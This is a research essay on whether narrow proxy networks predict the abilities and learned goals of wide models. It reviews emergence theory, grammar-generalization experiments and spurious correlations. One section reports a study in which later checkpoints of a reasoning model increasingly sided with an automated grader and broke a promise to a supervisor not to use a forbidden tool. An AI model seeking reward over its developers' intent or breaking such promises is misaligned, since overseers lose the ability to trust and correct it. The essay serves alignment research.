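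### The argument from convergence

As a μP network widens, its output on any input approaches a fixed value. Past some width, all networks give nearly the same output, so a model ten times as wide can do nothing that the narrower one couldn't. Vyas and colleagues found that losses, individual predictions and internal representations nearly agreed at widths that developers already use. If today's models are past that point, widening them should bring no new abilities.

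Suppose the training data, number of steps and depth stay fixed. Once a network's outputs on some set of inputs have converged as width increases, making the network wider won't change them, so it can't create an ability that would show up on those inputs.

However, the argument assumes too much to rule out emergence in real models. Nobody can check that the outputs have converged for inputs nobody has thought to test. The theorems behind the argument also hold depth and training data fixed as width grows, but developers increase all three together.

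### Abilities that need a minimum width

A family of networks can gain new abilities as they get wider, even if they converge to a limit. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied a problem in which each input consists of 32 bits and a label for one of five tasks. For each task, the network has to discover which three bits matter and determine whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Some tasks are much more common than others, with the share of task k proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is 0.6.

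Nam and colleagues treat each task as a skill and replace the network with a much simpler model that they can solve exactly. In the version for width, each skill takes up four hidden units, and the most common skills get their units first. With 16 units, the model learns four of the five skills and none of the fifth. With 20 units, it learns all five, and further widening changes nothing. Real two-layer networks roughly followed this pattern, although the results varied a lot because some networks happened to use units for rarer skills.

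The fifth skill accounts for only about 4.5% of the data, so models with and without it have similar average losses. With 10,000 skills, by the same rule, the rarest would not appear until the network had 40,000 units. Agreement on average loss is therefore weak evidence that networks agree on rare inputs. The CIFAR-10 networks of Ghosh and colleagues likewise agreed less on hard images than on easy ones. In their multi-index task, a learning rate that appeared settled suddenly shifted, which shows that judging convergence by eye can be misleading.

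How wide a network must be to behave like the infinite-width limit also depends on how long it trains. In the solvable model, N hidden units are enough only if N^(α+1) is much larger than the training time. With α = 0.6, training 16 times as long requires about 5.7 times the width.

### Sudden learning in an infinitely wide network

Infinite width wouldn't prevent sudden changes during training either. In the version of Nam and colleagues' model for training time, the strength of a skill is the product of two weights. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so the skill grows very slowly while both are small, then quickly, and stops when it reaches its target:

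R(t)/S = 1/(1 + (S/R(0) − 1) e^(−2ηpSt))

Here R(t) is the strength of the skill at time t, S is its target, p is its share of the data and η is the learning rate. If R starts at a millionth of its target, it takes about 11 units of time to reach 5% and only 6 more to reach 95%. The width doesn't appear in the formula, so a wider network would show the same S-shaped curve at the same time.

The waiting time is inversely proportional to p, so it is about 3 times as long for the second skill as for the first, and 13 times as long for the fifth. Nam and colleagues adjusted the speed of learning to match a network trained on a single skill. The formula then predicted when each of the five skills would appear in a network trained on all of them.

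This model has the skills built in, whereas a neural network has to discover them. In *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023) analyzed networks without built-in skills and found long plateaus in the error followed by rapid drops. They conjectured that an infinitely wide network learns the parts of a function one after another, at times that can be calculated. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026) proved the conjecture for the first two parts in *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*.

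In this setting, the target depends on a single direction in the input, and the output layer learns faster than the hidden layer by a factor of 1/ε. If the constants that describe the problem are all 1, the network learns the constant part of the target in a time of about ε log(1/ε) and the linear part in about √ε log(1/ε)/4. For ε = 0.0001, these times are about 0.001 and 0.023. The quadratic part becomes important at times of order ε^(1/4), or 0.1. In a simplified version of the equations for this stage, a small fraction of the neurons grow much larger while the rest change in a way that preserves what the network has already learned.

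More data can have the same effect as more time. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, studied networks with the same output scaling as μP, trained with added noise until their statistics stopped changing. With little data, every neuron fluctuates around a state that doesn't represent a nonlinear feature of the task. At a critical amount of data, some neurons jump to a state that represents the feature, and with still more data all of them do. Rubin and colleagues offer this as an explanation of grokking, in which a network's test accuracy stays poor for a long time and then rises suddenly. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, also connect grokking to a threshold in the number of training examples per input dimension. Their networks have a fixed number of hidden units,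 so the threshold doesn't depend on growing width.

Several newer models let the width grow in proportion to the number of inputs, whereas Tensor Programs holds that number fixed. The proportional limit may be closer to practice. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, asked which features of a target network even an ideal learner could recover from a given amount of data. A feature remains completely unrecoverable until its signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the remaining error, and then it becomes recoverable in a single jump. If the importance of feature i falls as 1/i, quadrupling the data doubles the number of recoverable features. Their derivation isn't a rigorous proof, but simulations agree with it.

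These jumps needn't appear in the overall loss. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can learn each feature abruptly while the total loss falls along a smooth power law, because the jumps happen at many different times. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence against sudden new abilities.

Larger networks may also take longer to learn some features. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) trained a network to imitate another of the same width. The network first learns a rough approximation to which all its neurons contribute, and its individual neurons start to match individual neurons of the target only later. At width k, the time until this matching begins grows as k^r/(log k)^(r−2), where r depends on the activation function and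 is at least 3. With r = 3, going from width 256 to 512 makes this time about seven times as long. If both networks train for the same number of steps, the larger one could therefore lack features that the smaller one has learned, although its target is also more complex.

Sudden learning disappears in some infinite-width limits. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that abruptly align with the target at finite width but become fixed-feature kernel models at infinite width, so enough extra width removes the transition. The models of Rubin and colleagues and of Gerbelot and Mourrat keep the transition because their scaling, like μP, preserves feature learning.

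### Jumps that come from the measurement

Some apparent jumps reflect only how researchers score a task. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves about 12% of the problems, while one that is right 99% of the time solves about 82%. The accuracy per step may have risen gradually with size, but a graph of solved problems would show a sudden jump. This kind of emergence is compatible with smooth convergence, and researchers can anticipate the jump by measuring the accuracy of each step.

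It doesn't explain every case, however. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that many breakthroughs are real in each model but depend partly on luck. Most studies train one model at each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seeds.

The main task was adding long numbers. The models trained on examples of up to length 35 and were tested on problems of length 40. At each size, 200 models started from different seeds. All models with one attention head per layer failed, as did all models with one or two layers. From two heads or three layers upward, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. As the models grew further, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually.

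Someone who trains only one model at each size sees a quite different pattern. The curve stays flat while each run happens to land in the failing group, then jumps at the first size where a run succeeds. The most common result also jumped abruptly, but at a larger size than the one where success first became possible. A typical scaling curve would therefore have put the real threshold at the wrong size.

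To check that their scoring hadn't created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with the model's loss on the worst token of each answer. This measure changes continuously, but the models still formed two groups.

The pattern also appeared in pretrained language models. The team reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models and continued training them on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, using 80 random resets for each mixture. When 5% of the data was MMLU, most of the models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around chance or better. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around chance or better at 10%. The loss on ordinary training text formed a single smooth cluster, so the split wasn't visible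 in it.

### What depth adds

A second task, counting from one number to another, separates the effects of width and depth. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 250 seeds at each size on sequences up to length 30 and tested them at length 60. Single-layer models were almost perfect at length 30, but all of them failed at length 60, at every width tested. The convergence argument holds for these models, since widening them produced no new behavior. But deeper models could do the task, and developers who scale up a model usually add layers as well.

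With four layers, increasing the width first lowered the average accuracy and then raised it. The successful runs kept improving throughout, so the dip came from fewer runs succeeding. Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate at all widths and don't mention μP, so a rate that suited some widths better than others may have contributed to the dip.

Depth can also make a model follow one rule more consistently without determining which rule it follows. In a grammar task where two rules fit the training examples, most three-layer models followed the correct rule about 70% of the time. Most six-layer models followed it every time, but some never did, although these models differed only in their random seed.

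### Could researchers predict a jump?

If sudden learning also happens in the infinite-width limit, a theory of the limit could in principle predict it. Vyas and colleagues suggest that this may be true of induction heads, but they didn't test it. An induction head is a pair of attention heads that lets a transformer continue a pattern from earlier in the text, such as predicting B after "A B … A". The first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position, and the second-layer head uses this to find what followed A last time. *How Transformers Get Rich*, a 2024 analysis of two-layer transformers, describes an abrupt switch from predictions based on short fixed sequences to this mechanism.

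Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, solved a model of the copying step. They first made the model infinitely wide, with a scaling similar to μP, and then worked out which attention pattern is most probable given the training data. The head can attend equally to all tokens or only to the previous one, which is what the task requires. With few examples, nearly equal attention is the most probable. At about 300 examples, attending to the previous token becomes more probable, and the loss drops abruptly.

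Without softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, the copying pattern develops gradually rather than in a jump. The theory doesn't determine whether an optimizer will find the most probable pattern, but networks trained with Adam went through the same transition. In this case, an infinite-width theory predicts both that a new ability appears suddenly and how much data it takes.

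Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) make a similar prediction about time in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. In their simplified transformer, the time until an induction head appears grows as the square of the context length, so doubling the context quadruples that time. In all these cases, though, the researchers knew which ability to look for. No existing theory can predict the full set of abilities that a language model will acquire from training on a large part of the internet.

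Without such a theory, a small model might still reveal an unexpected ability, but only if it trains for long enough. A copying model that stops training at 100 examples doesn't show what happens at 300. The GPT-3 proxies in *Tensor Programs V* trained on at most about 5% as many tokens as their target. Such a proxy can be used to find a good learning rate, but it can't reveal an ability that takes 100 billion tokens to appear. Training one of them on the target's full 300 billion tokens would have taken only about 0.6% of the target's compute. But narrow networks become less like wide ones as training continues, so a proxy of width 256 might acquire the ability much later than the target, or never.

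## Do models of different sizes generalize the same way from ambiguous data?

A model can learn a skill and still use it to follow the wrong rule, as the CoinRun agent did when it skillfully ran past the coin. To see whether size affects which rule a model learns, researchers train models of several sizes on data that fit two rules, then test them on inputs where the rules conflict. Many of these experiments use English grammar because it is easy to write training sentences that fit more than one rule.

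### Two rules for forming a question

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait." English speakers turn it into a question by moving "does" to the front. Two rules give this result. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "can"). The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, so it depends on how the words group into phrases.

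The rules conflict on "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." The hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" If the training data contain no examples of turning such a sentence into a question, the first word of the model's answer shows which rule it learned.

Early results favored the linear rule. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) trained three-layer transformers of width 128 from ten random seeds. The median model followed the hierarchical rule on 0.03% of test sentences, compared with 32.9% for one type of recurrent network. Changing the learning rate made no real difference.

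Petty and Frank used early stopping, which ends training once performance on familiar sentences stops improving. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps, long past that point. At the best depth, average accuracy on the conflict test was below 40% at the point where early stopping would have ended training, and it roughly doubled by the end of training.

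The training objective matters as well as the length of training. Murty and colleagues trained their models to predict every word of both the statement and the question, as language models do. Petty and Frank trained theirs to produce only the question. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives, and only language modeling led to the hierarchical rule on all their tasks. On English questions it averaged 76%. None of the other objectives matched this at any depth from 2 to 16 layers or any width from 64 to 1,024, and the closest reached 60%.

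A network can also contain both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained model that followed the hierarchical rule 30% of the time. Switching off some of its attention heads left a smaller network that always followed the hierarchical rule, and switching off a different set left one that always followed the linear rule. They could recover both smaller networks for most of training. They found the same pattern in models with 4, 8 or 16 heads per layer, but on average they recovered neither network from models with one head per layer. A change in size may therefore alter the balance between two rules a network already contains, which could make the outcome sensitive to small differences in training.

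### Depth and width in pretrained models

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, asked which features of a pretrained model favor the hierarchical rule. They fine-tuned variants of T5, Google's text-to-text transformer, on 100,000 ambiguous examples. Parameter count only moderately predicted accuracy at choosing the right auxiliary (rank correlation 0.58). With accuracy and parameter count rescaled to the same range, the slope of accuracy against parameter count was 0.70 when the extra parameters came from more layers, 0.25 when they came from wider perceptrons inside the blocks, and 0.13 when they came from a wider residual stream.

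One comparison shows the difference clearly. A wide model with 4 layers had more parameters than a narrow one with 12, but it did about equally well on questions and much worse at turning active sentences into passive ones. (These counts apply separately to the two halves of a T5 model, the encoder and the decoder.)

Mueller and Linzen also pretrained small models on either 5 million words of speech to children or 10 million words of Wikipedia. The table gives the share of conflict-test questions that began with the correct auxiliary.

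| Width | Layers | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8 | 62% | 7% |
| 384 | 8 | 68% | 35% |
| 512 | 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 768 | 8 | 61% | 45% |
| 1,024 | 8 | 57% | 26% |
| 512 | 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 512 | 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 512 | 16 | 70% | 48% |

Accuracy peaked at a width of 512 on both datasets. A researcher who tested only widths from 256 to 512 would have wrongly expected accuracy to keep rising in wider models. Extra depth helped up to 8 layers and made little difference after that. However, Mueller and Linzen pretrained each model only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

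The training text mattered at least as much as model size. The model with width 512 and 8 layers needed about a billion words of Wikipedia to choose the right auxiliary more than half the time, but it passed that level when trained on 5 million words of speech to children.

Adding layers can also make a model less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. Murty and colleagues trained models with 2 to 10 layers at width 512, using ten seeds for each depth. Most models of intermediate depth learned the rule, while the shallowest and deepest rarely or never did. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar task, by contrast, six-layer models were usually more consistent than three-layer ones. Deeper models are therefore more likely to learn the hierarchical rule only within a certain range of depths, and that range depends on the training setup.

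### Size and learning rate change together

None of these grammar studies scaled learning rates by μP. Mueller and Linzen fine-tuned every model at a learning rate of 0.00005. With Adam, a fixed rate moves the hidden activations up to four times as far per step at width 1,024 as at width 256. Without a block multiplier, the combined changes from 16 layers can be up to eight times as large as those from 2 layers. Comparing sizes at one learning rate therefore also compares different effective learning rates, and either model size or the effective learning rate could have caused the drop in accuracy beyond width 512.

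The learning rate can itself affect which rule a network learns. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies data in which one feature always predicts the correct label and another, which is easier to learn, usually does. Networks trained at large learning rates relied less on the easier feature. If the same holds for grammar, using the same learning rate at every width could create an apparent effect of width or hide a real one.

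Murty and colleagues' result on depth is somewhat less likely to be an artifact of the learning rate. They tried three rates, and the highest, 0.0001, worked best in every experiment, so the deepest models probably didn't fail because the rate was too high for them. The shallow models might still have done better at a higher rate than any they tried.

Larger models can also rely more on a misleading feature. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), which predates μP, divides the data into majority groups, in which a misleading feature agrees with the label, and minority groups, in which it doesn't. The minority groups therefore test whether a model relies on that feature. Increasing model size beyond what was needed to fit the training data lowered the average test error but raised the error on the worst-performing group. In synthetic data,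 removing the misleading feature eliminated this harm.

### Extending a fact or memorizing it

People who learn that robins have a certain bone expect sparrows to have it too, but are much less sure about whales. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tested whether language models extend facts in the same way. They invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree of categories. The training text stated only the entities' properties and never mentioned the categories. Entities in the same branch had more properties in common; the closest relatives shared six, and the most distant shared two.

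One entity also had an extra property that the text never stated for its closest relative. The data leave open whether this property belongs to that entity alone or to its whole category. To see how a model resolves this, the researchers measured the relative's induction advantage:

log p(property of its closest relative) − average log p(properties of more distant entities)

Both terms are probabilities the model assigns when completing a sentence about the relative. With natural logarithms, an advantage of 1 means the model assigns the close relative's property about 2.7 times the probability it assigns a typical distant one.

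Sobotka and colleagues mixed these facts into the continued training of two public model families, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion). Every model was trained on the invented facts in every batch for 5,000 steps. In both families, the induction advantage was smaller in larger models. The larger Pythia models also memorized the stated facts faster. The researchers suggest that a model that can quickly store each fact separately has less need to learn the categories. They add that larger models might learn the categories if trained on the facts more often.

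The effect of size is uncertain here too, because each model kept the learning rate of its original training run rather than one set by μP. Learning rate affects how fast a model memorizes, so differences in the effective rate could explain part of the trend. The Pythia models also differ in both width and depth, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

In a related experiment, the researchers introduced the same facts at different points in the original training of Pythia's 160-million-parameter model and OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model, using a single learning rate for each model. The later they introduced the facts, the larger the induction advantage tended to be. Larger size and longer pretraining therefore had opposite effects. Developers usually increase both together, and neither experiment shows which effect would be stronger.

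The order of the data also mattered. A model that had already learned one set of categories learned a conflicting set less well than a model that had never seen the first set. Two models of the same size could therefore generalize differently if they saw the same facts in a different order.

### Accidental correlations in chat training

Developers sometimes create ambiguous data by accident. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a family of chat models that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1. Its training data combine many collections, each meant to teach a particular behavior. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of these uses come from one collection of coding problems. The data therefore fit both "write code when the user wants code" and "write code when the user sounds formal." The trained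 model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code the user didn't ask for.

In another case, about 250 training examples taught the model to reject false claims about inventions, such as "James Watt invented the airplane." The model then denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues retrained models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples about true inventions, the models made this mistake less often.

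To test the effect of size, they compared the Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which share the same fine-tuning data. They added a trigger to ordinary prompts and measured how much the model's behavior changed. They did this for three correlations:

- Prompts in Malay or Indonesian led to very short answers.
- The words "Write a Python function" led to code without any introduction.
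- A character's backstory in a math problem led to a particular solution format.

All three models showed substantial effects from these correlations. The smallest picked them up most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. Testing the smallest model would therefore have revealed these problems in the data, but not how strong each would be in the largest model. Mishra and colleagues found a similar result with their multiple-choice version of CoinRun.

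Murray and colleagues used models that another team had already trained, so they couldn't match effective learning rates across sizes. The underlying Llama models also differed in more than width. Either problem could have hidden a trend.

### Longer training at a fixed size

Comparing checkpoints from a single training run avoids this problem because the model's size stays the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compared four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training. In such training, an automated grader scores the model's answers. Doing what the grader rewards and doing what the developers intend usually require the same behavior, so the training data fit both goals.

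To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference between the two copies' code shows whose preference the model follows. The researchers also tested conflicts involving OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law.

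Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

The team then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish the job only by using that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

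| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a test involving falsified reports showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, and found that none accounted for the change. Their evidence comes from one run of one model, so it can't show how much the trend would vary between runs.

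Longer training also changed the outcome in the grammar experiments, but there it moved models toward the intended rule. A small model that trains for less time than the target model could therefore favor a different rule even if width made no difference.

### The missing experiment

A brief search found no study that varies width under μP and then runs a conflict test. The closest are the grammar experiments by Mueller and Linzen and by Ahuja and colleagues, which vary width at a fixed depth but don't scale the learning rate by μP. It therefore remains unknown whether a model's choice between rules stops changing beyond a modest width under μP.

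Such an experiment would take little compute. Most of Ahuja and colleagues' models had only about 18 million parameters, and a researcher could train similar models at several widths under μP, on the same data and for the same number of steps. Each width would need many random seeds, because even at a single size, some of Ahuja and colleagues' language models followed the hierarchical rule on every test sentence while others followed it much less often.

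## Does hyperparameter transfer show that learned goals transfer too?

Until someone runs that experiment, a developer might lean on evidence that already exists, which is that hyperparameters tuned on a narrow network often work on a wide one. The argument from there to learned goals goes like this:

1. The best hyperparameters are the same at every width.
2. Therefore, narrow and wide networks train in the same way.
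3. Therefore, they learn the same function.
4. Therefore, they make the same choice on inputs where candidate goals conflict.

A brief search found supporters for parts of the argument, but nobody who defends all of it. Vyas and colleagues take the agreement they found across widths as a sign that infinitely wide networks could help explain fine-tuning and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and they want it to give AI safety work a rigorous foundation.

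Two networks of the same width that differ only in their random seed have essentially the same best hyperparameters. Yet in Zhao and colleagues' grammar task, most six-layer models followed the correct rule every time and some never did. Shared hyperparameters therefore don't guarantee that networks learn the same rule even at one width, so they can't guarantee it across widths.

### What a constant learning rate leaves out

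The best learning rate is one number, the lowest point on a curve of final loss against learning rate. Suppose the loss at width n is the sum of two parts:

Lₙ(η) = D(η) + Rₙ

D depends on the learning rate η but not on width, while Rₙ depends on width but not on η. The learning rate that minimizes Lₙ is therefore the one that minimizes D, whatever Rₙ is. If Rₙ is −0.2 at width 256 and −0.5 at width 4,096, the wider network has learned things that lower its loss by a further 0.3, but the best learning rate is the same. The language models that Ghosh and colleagues studied behaved roughly like this, and a few dominant directions determined the best rate.

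Transfer also doesn't show which infinite-width limit a family of networks is approaching. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* credits Everett and colleagues with showing that parameterizations other than μP also allow transfer if each layer has a suitable learning rate. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* mentions a large 2024 evaluation that led to a parameterization not equivalent to μP but no worse in practice. Non-equivalent parameterizations can have different limits, and networks in different limits can learn different things from the same data.

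Even in a network that nominally uses μP, hyperparameter transfer may come from something other than μP. Kosson and colleagues found that transfer in their language models depended on a form of weight decay that overrides μP's scaling for most of training. Hayou describes as a conjecture the idea that feature learning in the infinite-width limit is the main cause of transfer. The ridge penalty transfers very well in random-features regression, a model that learns no features.

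### From similar training to the same function

To check whether networks "train in the same way", researchers usually measure aggregate statistics such as the loss, the sharpness and the size of the updates. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to describe mainly such statistics, as statistical mechanics describes a gas without following each molecule. Networks can match on all of these statistics and still answer individual questions differently. They would learn the same function by definition if their outputs on every input followed the same path during training, but that is a much stronger condition than researchers usually test.

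The best evidence that networks of different widths learn similar functions comes from comparing their outputs directly, as Vyas and colleagues did. That evidence would hold even if the best learning rate changed with width. Simon and colleagues describe two image generators, one convolutional and one a transformer, that produced nearly identical images from the same random noise. There is no reason to expect two such different networks to share a best learning rate, so networks can learn similar functions without having the same best hyperparameters.

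Comparing internal representations is less conclusive. Simon and colleagues report that representations become more alike as models get larger and better, but they also cite recent work showing that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. They expect a mathematical theory of training to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and questions about a model's goals are questions about meaning.

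### Two goals with the same loss

A very small model shows why a hyperparameter search can't reveal which of two goals a network has learned. Its output depends on two cues, a and b:

f = w_A a + w_B b

In every training example the cues are equal, and the correct answer is their shared value. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is the error times that weight's cue. Since the cues are equal, gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount. Training can therefore fit the data by bringing the sum w_A + w_B to 1, but it never changes the difference w_A − w_B.

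Suppose one run starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.1. Training raises each weight by 0.4 to bring their sum from 0.2 to 1, so the run ends at 0.7 and 0.3. A second run starts with the same numbers swapped and ends at 0.3 and 0.7. On a conflict test with a = 1 and b = −1, the first model outputs 0.4 and follows cue A, while the second outputs −0.4 and follows cue B. At any given learning rate, the two runs have the same loss at every step, so they have the same best learning rate.

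Making the network wider doesn't necessarily determine which cue it follows. Take a μP network with one hidden layer, no nonlinearity, and random starting weights that treat the two cues alike. As the network widens, its output on the conflict test approaches 0, which is a tie between the cues. At any finite width n, the output differs from 0 by about 1/√n, with a random sign. Half of all runs therefore follow each cue, whether the width is 256 or 65,536.

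Real cues are rarely so evenly matched. If a were always three times as large as b, gradient descent would change w_A three times as fast as w_B, and most runs would come to rely on A. That preference would come from the data and the architecture, so it might be similar across widths, but we still couldn't detect it from the training loss.

A few examples that separate the cues don't help much either. If one example in 10,000 separates them, and following the wrong cue adds 2 to the loss on that example, the average loss rises by 0.0002. Differences between random seeds would normally hide a change that small. The examples may still influence what the network learns, as the randomly placed coins did in CoinRun, but a developer who looks only at average loss won't see that influence.

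*You Are What You Eat* (2025), which argues that alignment researchers need to understand how data shapes a network's internal structure, approaches the same problem through Bayesian inference. In the theory it draws on, singular learning theory, each solution has a score of roughly

Dℓ + λ log D

where D is now the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss, and λ measures its complexity. A lower score makes a solution more probable. Suppose the intended rule has a loss of 1.000 and a complexity of 60, while a shortcut has a loss of 1.001 and a complexity of 10. With 100,000 examples, the shortcut's extra loss adds 100 to its score, but its simplicity saves about 576, so the shortcut wins. With a million examples, the figures are 1,000 and about 691, and the intended rule wins. If the two losses are equal, more data of the same kind never rescues the intended rule.

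*You Are What You Eat* warns that for something as complicated as human values, many training sets may favor solutions that are dangerous and too simple. The theory describes Bayesian inference, so it is only a rough guide to gradient descent. It also doesn't guarantee that small and large networks will learn the same solution, because λ can depend on network size.

### A preference that reverses with width

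An example with assumed numbers shows how a narrow network can mislead even when a limit exists. Let a network's preference be the log of the probability it gives to cue A's answer minus the log of the probability it gives to cue B's, averaged over a fixed list of conflict tests. A run follows A if its preference is above zero. Suppose that across random seeds the preference follows a bell curve with

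mean = 0.1 − 51.2/n,  standard deviation = 4/√n

These formulas have the form theory predicts for finite-width bias and variance. An infinitely wide network has a preference of 0.1, so it assigns A's answer about 1.1 times the probability of B's.

| Width | Mean preference | Standard deviation | Runs that follow A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −0.300 | 0.354 | 20% |
| 256 | −0.100 | 0.250 | 34% |
| 512 | 0 | 0.177 | 50% |
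| 1,024 | 0.050 | 0.125 | 66% |
| 4,096 | 0.088 | 0.063 | 92% |
| 16,384 | 0.097 | 0.031 | 99.9% |

A researcher who trains one network of width 256 will probably see it follow B, while a network of width 4,096 will almost certainly follow A. Training more networks at width 256 would make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer, because averaging doesn't remove the bias. After 1,000 runs, the researcher would be very confident in it, having measured a mean preference of −0.1 with a standard error of about 0.008.

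The best learning rate could be identical at all six widths, since both answers fit the training data equally well.

The example also assumes that the only randomness comes from the starting weights. In Dufour and colleagues' image generators, the order of the data and the noise added during training mattered too. Suppose these sources add independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 at every width. Then the share of runs that follow A at width 4,096 falls from 92% to 77%, and about 16% of runs follow B even in the infinite-width limit. In that case, a developer could at best use small models to estimate the odds that a particular large run will follow A or B.

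### Why a small model can still be informative

The same example contains a good argument for studying small models. Because the preference approaches a limit, it can't keep changing sign forever unless that limit is zero. It reversed here because the limit was close to zero, and the same corrections would not reverse a clear preference. If the limit were 1 instead of 0.1, the mean at width 256 would be 0.8, and 99.9% of runs would follow A there too.

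Several narrow widths can also reveal a trend that one width hides. At widths 128 and 256, most runs follow B, but the mean rises from −0.3 to −0.1. If the bias shrinks as 1/n, doubling the width halves it, so the limit is

2 × (−0.1) − (−0.3) = 0.1

which is correct. With 150 seeds at each width, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.05. If compute grows with the square of the width, all 300 runs together take about three quarters of the compute of a single run at width 4,096.

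This method's weakness is that the researcher has to know how fast the bias shrinks. From the same two measurements, a bias that shrinks as 1/√n gives a preference of 0.26 at width 4,096, while one that shrinks as 1/n² gives −0.03 and predicts B. Measuring a third width helps, because the 1/√n, 1/n and 1/n² rules predict preferences of 0.04, 0 and −0.05 at width 512, but telling such close values apart takes many seeds. Vyas and colleagues found that late in training, even the loss doesn't follow the 1/n rule.

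A broader reason to trust that learned goals transfer across width is that networks seem to have much in common. If changing the architecture of an image generator barely alters its images, changing its width should matter even less. The Discretization Hypothesis, which treats real networks as approximations to infinite ones, also suggests that width should matter little. But Simon and colleagues state the hypothesis in terms of performance. They propose that finite-size effects usually make a network perform worse while saving resources, and they say that a general benefit from those effects that couldn't be obtained any other way would refute the hypothesis. A change in a network's goal that didn't affect its performance would not be evidence for or against it.

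Developers already use small models to make decisions about large ones, with some success. Khaddaj and colleagues used models with 125 million or more parameters to choose training data for a model with 760 million. The large model performed much better with the chosen data than with random data, whatever the size of the small model. The improvement started to shrink when the small model's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. Much smaller models could still track the large model's losses, so how small a proxy can be depends on what a researcher wants to predict. Neither result shows how small it can be for predicting goals.

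### A direct test

Testing whether learned goals transfer requires measuring preferences at several widths and checking whether the narrow networks' preferences predict those of the wide ones. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 post by alignment researchers, lists several questions that such a test should answer. One is how well a training run predicts another run with slightly different settings, and a narrow proxy is such a run. Another is whether the outcomes form a continuous range or a few distinct clusters.

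The training data should contain pairs of cues that always agree, such as the two grammar rules for forming a question. One pair isn't enough, since a strong preference may carry over to other widths and a weak one may not. With several dozen pairs, researchers could see how large a preference has to be at width 256 before it reliably predicts the preference at width 4,096. They should write the tests where the cues conflict before training, and keep them out of the hyperparameter search. They should also include ordinary test questions, because a narrow network's preference isn't meaningful if the network hasn't learned the task.

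Depth, attention head size, data, batch size and the number of steps should stay fixed while width varies. The networks should use μP and pass the coordinate check. Narrow networks learn more slowly, so preferences are worth comparing both at the same step and at the same training loss. If the preferences agree at equal loss but not at equal steps, the narrow networks have probably just learned less so far. A second set of runs could then lengthen training with width, as developers do in practice. Changing both from the start would make it impossible to tell which one affected the preferences.

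Many seeds are essential. A commenter on the path dependence post points to a public set of language models with five seeds at each of two sizes and 600 checkpoints. Those models are useful for studying how behavior changes during training, but five seeds are too few for this purpose. In the two-cue example, most runs at width 256 follow B, but in a sample of five runs, the majority would follow A about 23% of the time.

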